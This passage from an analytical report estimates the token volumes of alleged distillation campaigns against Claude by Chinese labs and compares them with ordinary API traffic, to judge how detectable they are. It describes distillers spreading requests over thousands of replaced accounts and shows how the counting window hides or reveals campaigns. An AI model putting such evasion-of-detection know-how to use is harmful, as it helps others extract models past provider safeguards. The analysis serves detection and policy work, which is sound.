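At that size, Alibaba's exchanges came to 2.6 trillion raw tokens. Each call added only about 1,100 tokens of new text to the trajectory, or 165 billion across the campaign. The other 94% was text that Claude had already processed. Longer agent sessions would widen the gap between raw tokens and new text. The Claude Code user described earlier averaged 480,000 raw tokens per request, of which Claude wrote about 630. At those averages, Alibaba's exchanges would have come to 73 trillion raw tokens but only 95 billion tokens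 of output.

Alibaba wanted written reasoning, however, which makes outputs longer. If each exchange had been a separate hard problem with a reasoning trace as long as the average in OpenThoughts3, Claude would have written about 1.8 trillion tokens. Claude could therefore have written anywhere from about 0.1 trillion to 1.8 trillion tokens for Alibaba. That range is the one to compare with training datasets, while the raw count is the one to compare with a customer's total API traffic.

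*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic said in October it had turned away paying distillers whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens. This allows a rough check on the number of tokens per exchange. The five campaigns in the September report total about 190 million exchanges, which would come to 0.4 trillion tokens at 2,000 tokens each, 1.9 trillion at 10,000 and 4.7 trillion at 25,000. If the refused traffic was about as large as the traffic Anthropic had counted, 2,000 is too low. That is a big assumption, because the refused traffic may have come from other periods or other distillers.

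The agencies' "billions of tokens" sounds much smaller. If billions of tokens across millions of exchanges means about a thousand tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 151 billion tokens, not counting the other five companies or the other American models. Most of the gap is probably loose wording, since "billions" can cover hundreds of billions, just as "millions" covers 151 million exchanges.

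NSA, CISA and FBI may also have worked from older information, since they date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, months before the period Anthropic counted. Or they may have counted only the text the companies collected, leaving out repeated input. A thousand tokens per exchange would be close to the amount of new text in the agent example above. The agencies also write that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, which is in line with the 7 to 85 billion that Anthropic's count implies for the same company's use of Claude. Their overall phrase makes sense as a minimum, but it is too vague to serve as a second estimate.

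### Daily and per-account rates

Dividing each campaign's count by the length of its period makes the campaigns comparable. Where Anthropic also gave the number of accounts for the same period, we can calculate the average activity per account.

| Campaign | Exchanges per day | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 1.6 million | not given for the whole period | unknown |
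| Alibaba, peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 250,000 | not given for the whole period | unknown |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests, 10 days | 30,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| DeepSeek, July | 860,000 | not given | unknown |
| Zhipu, 10 days in June | 77,000 to 300,000 | 273 | 280 to 1,100 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 20,000 | 1,500 | 13 |

Zhipu's range depends on whether the 273 accounts handled only the 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning program or all 3 million.

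At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's peak comes to 30 billion tokens a day. The other two exchange sizes give 6 billion and 75 billion. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have averaged 16 billion tokens a day from May to July, and DeepSeek 9 billion a day in July.

Anthropic put Alibaba's peak at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, across more than 3,500 accounts. That is slightly under 860 exchanges per account, or about one every 100 seconds around the clock. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the average account would have used about 8.6 million tokens that day. A program can easily send that many requests, and so can a person working with a coding agent. The developer in the Claude Code log averaged about 1,140 a day.

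The low rates in the table are harder to interpret because they assume every account was active throughout, but Anthropic was banning accounts and the distillers were replacing them. If each of the 25,000 accounts in the June letter lasted five days, only about 2,800 would have been active at any one time, and each would have made 230 exchanges a day instead of 26. This may also be why the letter has a figure of 25,000 accounts and the September report only 3,500 at the peak.

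Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated requests from other customers. The provider would see more traffic from an account in such a network than that account's share of the distillation count.

Averages can also hide a few very busy accounts. In the February disclosure, 24,000 accounts made 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 each. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If it used 500, they averaged 6,800 exchanges each, about twelve times the average for accounts used by DeepSeek and MiniMax.

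### How reliable the counts are

All the exchange counts for named companies come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported US export controls on chips. In the February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for those controls. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of the counts, and SCSP calls them allegations by a provider.

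The claim that the campaigns happened has some outside support. In February Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The US agencies accuse five of the companies for which Anthropic gives counts, all except Xiaomi. They also name StepFun, for which Anthropic gives no count.

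The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI has errors of its own, or at least a muddled timeline. The agencies list models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had been available since January. DeepSeek could have used those models for later versions, but not in the period the agencies give. The advisory is therefore some evidence that DeepSeek used American models, but weaker evidence for any particular detail.

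The Chinese government rejects the accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) quotes a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson who called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and had not responded to the state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Chen and Zhang interviewed Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese technology and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic accused SenseTime too in September. So far there are no figures that compete with Anthropic's.

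If Anthropic attributed the traffic correctly, its counts probably understate the total distillation by these companies. They cover only Claude traffic that Anthropic could trace to a laboratory, during periods it chose to report. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, so counts of its own requests may not include all the material it trained on. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory also describes distillation of GPT, Gemini and Grok, but no provider of those models has published counts for each company as Anthropic has.

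The same counts overstate the amount of training data because they include cleaning, grading, failed requests and answers that the laboratory threw away. New defences have probably widened this gap. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that these defences cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, so a distiller might now get far less useful reasoning from the same number of requests.

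### The dispute over the effect

The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy. They also say that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That missing cost can't be calculated without a count of DeepSeek's requests from that time. In February, Anthropic made the slightly weaker claim that the rapid advances of Chinese laboratories depend in significant part on American models.

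Lambert disagrees in the Interconnects post. He calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges barely a substantive experiment, says they were probably the work of a small team, and expects them to have a negligible effect on its next model. He accepts that the volumes for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training (the stages after pretraining, including SFT and reinforcement learning). But he doubts that distillation is crucial to what these laboratories can do, or that anyone could easily measure how much it has helped them catch up with American models.

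Lambert's main reason is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. Generating the student model's own attempts takes most of the computing power, and no amount of text from Claude can replace those attempts.

Lambert was writing in February, and some counts reported since then are much larger. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nine times the total for all three laboratories in the disclosure he discussed, and DeepSeek's exchanges in just two weeks of July were about 80 times the count he dismissed. The later figures undercut his point about DeepSeek's volume but don't affect his argument about reinforcement learning. Evidence of how the laboratories used Claude does weaken that argument. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek was using Claude as a live grader in reinforcement learning, because its access was spread over so many accounts. Anthropic has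 since reported that Zhipu used Claude to judge model outputs, to score and filter training data, and to write tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi used it to produce data for reinforcement learning. Because tasks can be reused, these exchanges could support far more training than one would expect from their number.

Benchmark trends do not establish whether distillation helped Chinese models catch up. SCSP's web report tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the earliest campaign for which Anthropic gives dates. Distillation may have contributed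 earlier, as the agencies allege for DeepSeek, and may have helped Moonshot catch up in 2026. SCSP cautions that the convergence does not show what caused it, and credits Chinese laboratories with genuine engineering gains.

Anthropic's own experiments are more direct evidence. According to 许, Anthropic trained one student model on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the first scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%, a difference of about 43 problems. This supports the view that reasoning is the valuable part of what a distiller collects. But it does not show how much either student improved, because that would require their scores before training, or how many tokens the improvement took.

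Anthropic also reports that in its research, distillation significantly improved coding, agent tasks and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected in these campaigns. It gives no numbers, but published recipes also suggest that fewer exchanges can be enough. OpenThoughts3 has 1.2 million answers, fewer than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. At Alibaba's peak rate, collecting 1.2 million exchanges would take under ten hours. If Anthropic's new defences had deprived Alibaba of 99% of its data, it would still have had about 1.5 million exchanges.

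## How much large companies and aggregators use

Ordinary traffic on the APIs that distillers use is large and growing fast. Google's API processed about 46 trillion tokens a day in October 2026. Hundreds of companies average billions of tokens a day, and one team of three programmers averaged 20 billion. But much of this traffic is input that agents send repeatedly, so the amount of newly written text can be several hundred times smaller than the total.

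### Whole platforms

At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day. According to Willison's (2025) *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, chief executive Sam Altman said in the keynote that the 2023 figure was 200 million a minute. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 15 billion a minute.

Google reports a new token rate with its quarterly results. The rate more than quadrupled in a year, based on the last five figures, which Rijo (2026) collected in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

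| Provider | Reported | Tokens per minute | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | for 2023 | 0.2 billion | 0.3 trillion |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 billion | 8.6 trillion |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | over 15 billion | 22 trillion |
| Google | third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | 10 trillion |
| Google | fourth quarter of 2025 | over 10 billion | 14 trillion |
| Google | first quarter of 2026 | 16 billion | 23 trillion |
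| Google | second quarter of 2026 | 22 billion | 32 trillion |
| Google | third quarter of 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 46 trillion |

At the latest rate, Google's API handles about 1.4 quadrillion tokens in a 30-day month. Google's *Q4 earnings call* describes this rate as direct API use by customers, so the figure probably excludes Google's own products, such as the Gemini app and the AI answers in Search.

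OpenAI's figure is eight months old. Google's rate doubled between its first-quarter and third-quarter results. If OpenAI's rate grew as fast, it would have reached about 30 billion tokens a minute by October, but this is only a guess. Both companies combine input, cached input and output into a single total, so it is hard to tell how much text their models generated.

### Aggregators

OpenRouter, the aggregator with the best public statistics, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That is 30 trillion a day, about two-thirds of Google's API rate in October. OpenRouter's weekly traffic had grown 29-fold from 7.18 trillion tokens a year earlier.

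A provider sees only the part of this traffic that goes to its own models. One DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, and the six Chinese models in that week's top nine together processed 111 trillion. The three American models in the top nine together processed 19 trillion, or 2.7 trillion a day.

That is still very large for one customer. In early September, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with 12.9 trillion tokens, apparently for one week. If so, OpenRouter's users were sending this model about 1.8 trillion tokens a day. Some users supply their own API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software to a provider), so OpenAI would presumably see their requests under their own accounts rather than OpenRouter's. The rankings leave out requests that users keep private.

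Volumes can be much smaller for the most expensive models. In September, OpenRouter's front page showed 50.9 billion tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 and 3.8 trillion for Gemini 3.7 Flash, though the Claude model had only just come out. OpenRouter can also reach Claude models through Amazon, Google or Anthropic, so none of the three necessarily sees all of its Claude traffic.

More than 250,000 applications use OpenRouter. Those it features are the software-building tools Replit and Kilo Code and the general-purpose agent Hermes Agent. Each month OpenRouter labels every API key as human, mixed or agentic, based on how it seems to be used. In October 2026, agentic keys accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's 790 trillion tokens, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The October total was 37% higher than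 September's and nearly 25 times January's.

At its weekly rate of November 2025, OpenRouter would have handled about 32 trillion tokens in a month. Based on these shares, agentic keys would have used about 2.5 trillion of those and the rest 29 trillion, compared with 600 trillion and 190 trillion in October 2026. Agentic traffic therefore grew about 240-fold, and all other traffic between six- and sevenfold.

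### How much of the total is new text

In the Claude Code log described earlier, the developer's agent sent about 760 input tokens for every token the model wrote. The 43 developers Zhu and colleagues traced sent 294 input tokens per output token. By contrast, in OpenAI's sample record of one reasoning request, the model wrote about 16 tokens for each input token.

At these two ratios, a trillion tokens of agent traffic contains only 1.3 to 3.4 billion output tokens, whereas a trillion tokens of requests like the sample record would contain 940 billion.

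If the agent ratios hold for OpenRouter's October traffic, the 600 trillion tokens from agentic keys included 0.8 to 2 trillion tokens of output. The other 190 trillion tokens would have included 3.8 trillion tokens of output if even 2% were output. So the quarter of the traffic that did not come from agents may have contained most of the text that models wrote. However, the ratios come from software developers, and other agents may reread less.

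### Single customers

The best figures on large customers come from Google. Nearly 150 of its cloud customers each processed about a trillion tokens in the 12 months to October 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Google's CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive Pichai (2026) told investors that by July 2026 nearly 500 customers had each used more than a trillion tokens, and more than 2,000 enterprises had each used over 100 billion.

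A trillion tokens a year averages 2.7 billion a day, and 100 billion a year averages 274 million. These are minimums, and given the growth, most of these customers were probably well above their yearly average by July.

Google doesn't say how far above a trillion tokens a year its largest customers are, but its two customer counts allow a rough guess. About a quarter of the customers that use more than 100 billion also use more than a trillion. If the same fraction held for the next tenfold increase, about 125 customers would use more than 10 trillion tokens a year, or 27 billion a day. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because after two more tenfold increases, eight customers would each use more than a quadrillion tokens a year, and together they would exceed the roughly 7 quadrillion that Google's quarterly rates imply for its whole API.

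The usual evidence for heavy use of OpenAI's API is a list of 30 customers that had each used more than a trillion tokens. It circulated online after the October 2025 conference where OpenAI displayed the names of top API users. The list includes Duolingo, Salesforce, Shopify, T-Mobile and OpenRouter. It is not an official ranking, and versions differ. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Trillion-Token Club Exposes Who's Leading at AI* discusses Uber as a leading example, but Uber isn't among the 30.

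The trillion tokens are also a running total with no start date. A customer that took two years to reach a trillion averaged 1.4 billion a day, and one that took six months averaged 5.5 billion. Thirty customers with exactly a trillion each would have used 30 trillion tokens, less than four days of OpenAI's API traffic at the time. The top 30's actual total was presumably higher, because some of them must have used far more than a trillion.

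Analytics India Magazine concludes that the heaviest users are established companies and that startups are the exception. The circulated list only partly supports this, since nearly half the names are startups. Several, including Cognition, CodeRabbit and Warp, sell coding tools. A coding-tool company can reach these volumes with few customers because it pays for the tokens that all its users' agents consume. The developer in the Claude Code log averaged 548 million tokens a day, and a tool with 1,000 users like that would pass a trillion tokens in two days. Most developers use far less, but a tool with 10,000 users at a tenth of that rate would reach a trillion just as fast.

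### Heavy individual users

Altman said in June 2026 that "the token leader at OpenAI" was using 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Given that wording, the person is most likely an employee, not a customer. Altman added that OpenAI had found someone elsewhere who used even more. Huanqiu's *奥特曼自曝OpenAI内部有人月耗1000亿token* (2026) also describes the 100 billion tokens as an internal record that an outside user had beaten.

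Altman's number doesn't fit well with other reports about OpenAI's staff. The Miami Herald mentions a New York Times report that one employee used 210 billion tokens, and Huanqiu gives the period as one week. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source project OpenClaw and joined OpenAI in February 2026, posted a screenshot showing 603 billion tokens in 30 days. Altman may have meant a typical month or left out shared accounts. His figure is best read as a rough indication of one very heavy user's consumption, and it was probably low even at the time.

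Steinberger's account is the best documented of these cases. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, a team of three people ran about 100 copies of the coding agent Codex, which made 7.6 million requests. The bill was $1,305,088.81, and OpenAI covered it. The account therefore averaged:

- 20 billion tokens and 253,000 requests a day
- 79,000 tokens a request
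- $2.16 per million tokens

At the rate OpenAI reported in March, these three people would have accounted for about one in every 1,100 tokens on its API. At the two ratios measured for coding agents, though, the models would have generated only 0.8 to 2 billion of the 603 billion tokens.

Few developers have an employer who will pay a bill like that, so this is close to the extreme for a small team in early 2026, though it may not be for long. Machine Heart's *Spending $1.3 M on Tokens in One Month* reports Steinberger's estimate that the cost would have been about 70% lower without "fast mode", a more expensive setting. That would be about $390,000, or $0.65 per million tokens.

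### Estimating tokens from spending

Companies disclose spending more often than tokens. The conversion is simple in principle:

$$\text{tokens} = \frac{\text{spending}}{\text{average price per token}}$$

The average price depends heavily on how much of the traffic is cached input and how much is output. The traffic of the 43 developers was 95.5% cached input, 4.2% other input and 0.34% output. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, a million of their tokens would cost, in dollars,

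$$0.955 \times 0.20 + 0.042 \times 8 + 0.0034 \times 40 \approx 0.66.$$

The table does the same for three other workloads. The two agent rows use measured traffic, while the input and output shares in the other two rows are assumptions. For simplicity, all input not read from the cache is priced as fresh input.

| Workload | Cached input | Output | Price per million tokens | Tokens for $1 million | Output tokens for $1 million |
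|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Claude Code developer | 99.2% | 0.13% | $0.31 | 3.2 trillion | 4 billion |
| 43 developers using coding agents | 95.5% | 0.34% | $0.66 | 1.5 trillion | 5 billion |
| Short requests without caching | 0% | 25% | $16 | 63 billion | 16 billion |
| Long answers to short prompts | 0% | 80% | $34 | 30 billion | 24 billion |

A million dollars buys anywhere from 30 billion to 3.2 trillion tokens, a range of about a hundredfold. The number of output tokens varies only about sixfold and can't exceed 25 billion at a price of $40 per million. Spending is therefore a poor guide to total tokens but a fairly good guide to how much text a customer could have collected from a given model.

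These estimates can be applied to Anthropic's large customers. The number spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February 2026 to over 1,000 by early April, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives the same April figure. Both use annualised spending, which projects a customer's recent spending over a full year, so some of these customers had not yet spent $1 million.

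At the prices in the table, a customer who spends exactly $1 million a year uses between 82 million and 8.9 billion tokens a day. The upper end is more realistic for a company whose developers use coding agents all day, and the lower end for one that generates long documents. Customers on cheaper models would get more tokens for the same money.

Drawing on Anthropic's securities filing, Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000. By the same method, $100,000 buys 3 to 325 billion tokens. These counts give only a minimum for each group and don't show how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its very largest customers.

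For Anthropic as a whole, the method gives only a very wide range. Sacra's figures imply revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $184 million a day. If all of that were API spending on Fable 5.2, it would buy 12 trillion tokens a day at the price for short requests, or 280 trillion at the price for the 43 developers. Google's 46 trillion falls between the two. Even this range is rough, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from subscriptions and other models.

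OpenAI's researchers use about $600 worth of tokens a day on average, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. At Steinberger's average prices with and without fast mode, $600 buys 280 to 920 million tokens and $7,000 buys 3.2 to 10.8 billion. A researcher who uses $7,000 worth in a day may therefore use more tokens that day than the daily average of a Google customer that uses a trillion a year.

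Prices also change quickly, so old conversions between spending and tokens are unreliable. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so its successor is 20% cheaper. On OpenRouter, paid token use rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026 while spending rose only 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average price per token therefore fell by 83%, and converting November's spending at January's average price would underestimate the tokens by a factor of almost six. The average falls when users switch to cheaper models as well as when providers cut prices, so this does not mean that any particular model became 83% cheaper.

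### Legitimate work that resembles data generation

Much of the heavy use described so far comes from coding agents or from products that answer users' questions. Other customers send large batches of similar prompts and store every answer, as distillers do.

Labelling is probably the simplest case. Suppose an online shop wants a model to put 20 million products into categories. If each request has 800 tokens of instructions and product text and gets a 20-token answer, the job takes 16.4 billion tokens. The prompts all start with the same instructions, and a program may send them all within a few days. The shop receives only 0.4 billion tokens of output, but an observer who saw only the number of requests could easily mistake the job for a distillation campaign.

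Labels can also become training data. Guha and colleagues sent 10,000 labelling requests about Supreme Court opinions, then trained a small model on the results. A company that labels its own products might do the same to save money, and its requests would look the same as those for ordinary labelling.

Evaluation looks even more like distillation. A company choosing between models, or testing a new version of its own agent, picks hard problems with checkable answers and runs each one several times. One run of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified would take about 250 million raw tokens, at the 508,000 tokens per attempt estimated for OpenThoughts-Agent. Testing ten settings with five runs each would take 12.7 billion tokens and produce 25,000 complete trajectories, each marked as passed or failed, compared with 10,000 in OpenThoughts-Agent's trial datasets. The company would have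 collected this data without intending to train a model, although covering only 500 different problems limits its value for training.

Generating synthetic test data, by contrast, takes short prompts and long answers. A bank might want a million invented customer conversations to test its call-centre software without exposing real customers. At 2,000 tokens each, the conversations would total 2 billion output tokens and cost about $80,000 at Fable 5.2's output price. That equals the upper estimate of output for Steinberger's account, though the job would use less than a hundredth as many tokens in total. A good test set also needs variety, so the bank would deliberately vary topics and personas, as a distiller would.

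Round-the-clock automated use is normal too. PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days* says Steinberger's agents scan for security flaws, among other jobs, and Machine Heart describes them reviewing every proposed code change and reported problem. For its 2026 developer conference, OpenAI advertised a session on a Codex run that spent more than 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break, keeping software builds and tests working. Another session was about a reviewer that challenges coding agents' output, which is the same kind of judging distillers use to filter training data. OpenAI also planned to teach customers to cut costs with its Batch API, which takes many requests at once and returns the answers later.

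Finally, some customers have permission to train on a model's answers. A company may use a large model to write examples for fine-tuning a smaller one from the same provider, or negotiate the right to train a narrow model that doesn't compete with the teacher. Both are technically distillation, and their prompts, answers and volume can be identical to those of a prohibited campaign. To tell them apart, the provider would have to know what the contract allows and what the customer did with the answers.

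## The two volumes side by side

A 20-billion-token SFT set contains fewer tokens than a large API customer uses in a month, and Google's API handles that many in under a minute. Alibaba's campaign, the largest known, was much bigger. If it had all come from one account, that account would have ranked between roughly 70th and 310th among Google's customers on the campaign's peak day. But Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts that day, and each sent about as many requests as a busy developer. The comparison also depends heavily on which tokens are counted. If only output tokens are counted, the SFT set can be 200 times as large as a large customer's monthly total.

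### Four workloads and three yardsticks

The smallest workload is s1K. Its dataset contains about 5 million tokens, but the teacher processed roughly 0.3 billion to produce it.

The share of answers kept for the 20-billion-token Olmo 3 SFT set is unknown. In other projects, 58% to 74% of answers passed a check for correctness. If two-thirds were kept for Olmo 3, the distillation volume would be 30 billion tokens.

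The 400-billion-token figure is Lambert's upper estimate, in the Interconnects post, for the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. It combines the two laboratories into one campaign and assumes 25,000 tokens per exchange. It needs no adjustment for answers the distiller throws away, because a provider's count already includes them.

At the same 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges from May to July come to 3.8 trillion tokens. Producing a synthetic pretraining corpus can take just as many. Language models wrote 1.9 trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC, mostly by rephrasing web pages. If the originals were about as long as the new versions, the models also read about 1.9 trillion, for a total of about 3.8 trillion.

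The heavy customer in this comparison uses 100 billion tokens a month, Altman's figure for one extreme user. A Google customer that uses a trillion tokens a year averages slightly less, at 83 billion a month. The aggregator is OpenRouter, which processes 210 trillion tokens a week, and the platform is Google's API, which processes 46 trillion a day.

| Workload | Kept tokens | Distillation volume | Heavy customer's month | OpenRouter's week | Google's API day |
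|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 5 million | 0.3 billion | 0.3% | 0.0001% | 0.0007% |
| Olmo 3 SFT set | 20 billion | 30 billion | 30% | 0.014% | 0.07% |
| Moonshot and MiniMax | unknown | 400 billion | 4 times | 0.19% | 0.9% |
| Alibaba | unknown | 3.8 trillion | 38 times | 1.8% | 8% |

At Google's rate of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, the Olmo workload would take about a minute, the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges 13 minutes, and the Alibaba campaign two hours.

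Converting from kept tokens matters little for the Olmo set. Its 20 billion kept tokens alone would be a fifth of the heavy customer's monthly volume and 0.01% of OpenRouter's weekly volume. For s1K, the conversion multiplies the volume by sixty, but the result is still tiny. Sacra describes an experiment in which about 950 Claude agents searching biological datasets used 210 million tokens, two-thirds of the s1K workload, in 21 hours.

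### Over a day, a month or a quarter

The next table spreads each workload over three periods and compares its daily rate with the daily averages of the heavy customer (3.3 billion tokens), OpenRouter (30 trillion) and Google's API (46 trillion).

| Workload | Collected over | Tokens a day | Heavy customer | OpenRouter | Google's API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 1 day | 0.3 billion | 0.09 times | 0.001% | 0.0007% |
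| | 30 days | 10 million | 0.003 times | 0.00003% | 0.00002% |
| | 90 days | 3 million | 0.001 times | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| Olmo 3 SFT set | 1 day | 30 billion | 9 times | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| | 30 days | 1 billion | 0.3 times | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| | 90 days | 0.3 billion | 0.1 times | 0.001% | 0.0007% |
| Moonshot and MiniMax | 1 day | 400 billion | 120 times | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| | 30 days | 13 billion | 4 times | 0.04% | 0.03% |
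| | 90 days | 4.4 billion | 1.3 times | 0.015% | 0.01% |
| Alibaba | 1 day | 3.8 trillion | 1,140 times | 13% | 8% |
| | 30 days | 127 billion | 38 times | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| | 90 days | 42 billion | 13 times | 0.14% | 0.09% |

The one-day rows for the two campaigns are hypothetical. Alibaba would have needed 50 times its peak rate to finish in a day. The Olmo set could be generated in a day at Alibaba's peak rate. At 11,600 tokens per answer, the average in OpenThoughts3, it would take about 2.6 million requests, slightly fewer than Alibaba sent on its busiest day.

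How large the Olmo set looks therefore depends on the period over which a monitor counts tokens. If the distiller collects the set in one day, it is nine times the heavy customer's daily average but less than a third of that customer's monthly total.

Google's two customer counts from July 2026, nearly 500 above a trillion tokens a year and more than 2,000 above 100 billion, allow a rough ranking. A simple curve through both points is

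$$N(v) \approx 500 \times v^{-0.6},$$

where $N$ is the number of customers that use at least $v$ trillion tokens a year. Over 90 days, the Olmo workload runs at a rate that about 1,800 customers match or exceed. About 370 match the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges, and about 100 match Alibaba's campaign. Over 30 days the numbers fall to about 900, 190 and 50.

The figures above a trillion tokens a year are extrapolations, and Google has published no data to check them against. They probably undercount customers of this size, because usage was growing fast and a yearly total lags behind the current rate.

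### One model instead of a platform

Platform totals include a lot of traffic on cheap models that few distillers would choose as teachers. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests to many models, as OpenRouter does. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August. Yicai Global reports that two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 80 of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the November week. A developer who wants an open-weight teacher can also run it privately, where no API provider sees the traffic.

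No provider publishes the total for its strongest model, but three partial figures exist for Claude:

- OpenRouter's front page showed 51 billion tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, apparently for one week and soon after its release.
- OpenRouter's ranking to 6 September has no Claude model in the top ten. The tenth model had 2.35 trillion tokens, so no Claude model can have had more in the public count. The real figure for the most popular one was probably not far below, since Sacra puts Claude Opus 5 in ninth place three weeks earlier.
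- Anthropic's revenue gives a much rougher figure for all its customers. Sacra reports $17 billion for the third quarter, and usage-based charges made up 79% of revenue over the first nine months. That comes to about $146 million a day. If a tenth of it went on the strongest model, the prices used earlier for short requests and for the 43 developers' agents ($16 and $0.66 per million tokens) imply 0.9 to 22 trillion tokens a day. The tenth is a guess, and a larger share would make every workload look smaller.

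Collected over 90 days, the four workloads compare with these figures as follows.

| Workload | Tokens a week | Fable 5.1 on OpenRouter | Ceiling for a Claude model on OpenRouter | Strongest Claude model, all customers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 23 million | 0.05% | 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Olmo 3 SFT set | 2.3 billion | 5% | 0.1% | 0.002% to 0.04% |
| Moonshot and MiniMax | 31 billion | 61% | 1.3% | 0.02% to 0.5% |
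| Alibaba | 296 billion | 5.8 times | 13% | 0.2% to 5% |

Large campaigns are much easier to spot in the traffic of a single model, especially for an aggregator. If Alibaba had sent everything through OpenRouter, it would have been among the largest users of any Claude model there. Even the Olmo workload would have equaled a twentieth of Fable 5.1's early traffic. For Anthropic, which has many other customers, Alibaba's campaign would have been at most a few percent of the model's tokens.

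But distillers don't always pick the strongest model. Anthropic says Alibaba targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model. Ordinary customers tend to leave an older model when a better one appears, so a distillation campaign of steady volume makes up a growing share of the older model's traffic and may stand out more there than on the newest model.

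### One account, a linked group and the platform

At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's peak was 30 billion tokens a day. How large that volume looks depends heavily on whether a monitor totals the tokens for one account, a group of accounts or all traffic.

The average Alibaba account used 8.6 million tokens that day. The developer in the Claude Code log used over 60 times as many and made more requests, so the Alibaba account would have looked like a less active customer.

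Output volume could distinguish the account from the developer, depending on what the exchanges contained. If every exchange contained a reasoning trace of 11,600 tokens, Claude wrote 10 million tokens a day for the account, 14 times what it wrote for the developer. If each exchange was instead a step in an agent task and added about 1,100 tokens, the difference would almost disappear.

A provider that linked all 3,500 accounts would see a single customer using 30 billion tokens a day. About 120 customers use at least that much, according to the curve fitted to Google's figures. Steinberger's three-person team used less, at 20 billion a day.

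Anthropic's largest customers are bigger still. According to Sacra, the top five brought in 21% of third-quarter revenue, or an average of $7.7 million a day each. If they had spent it all on long answers from Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, each would have used about 180 billion tokens a day, six times Alibaba's peak. With cheaper work, they would have used even more tokens. Some of them may be cloud companies or coding tools that serve many users of their own.

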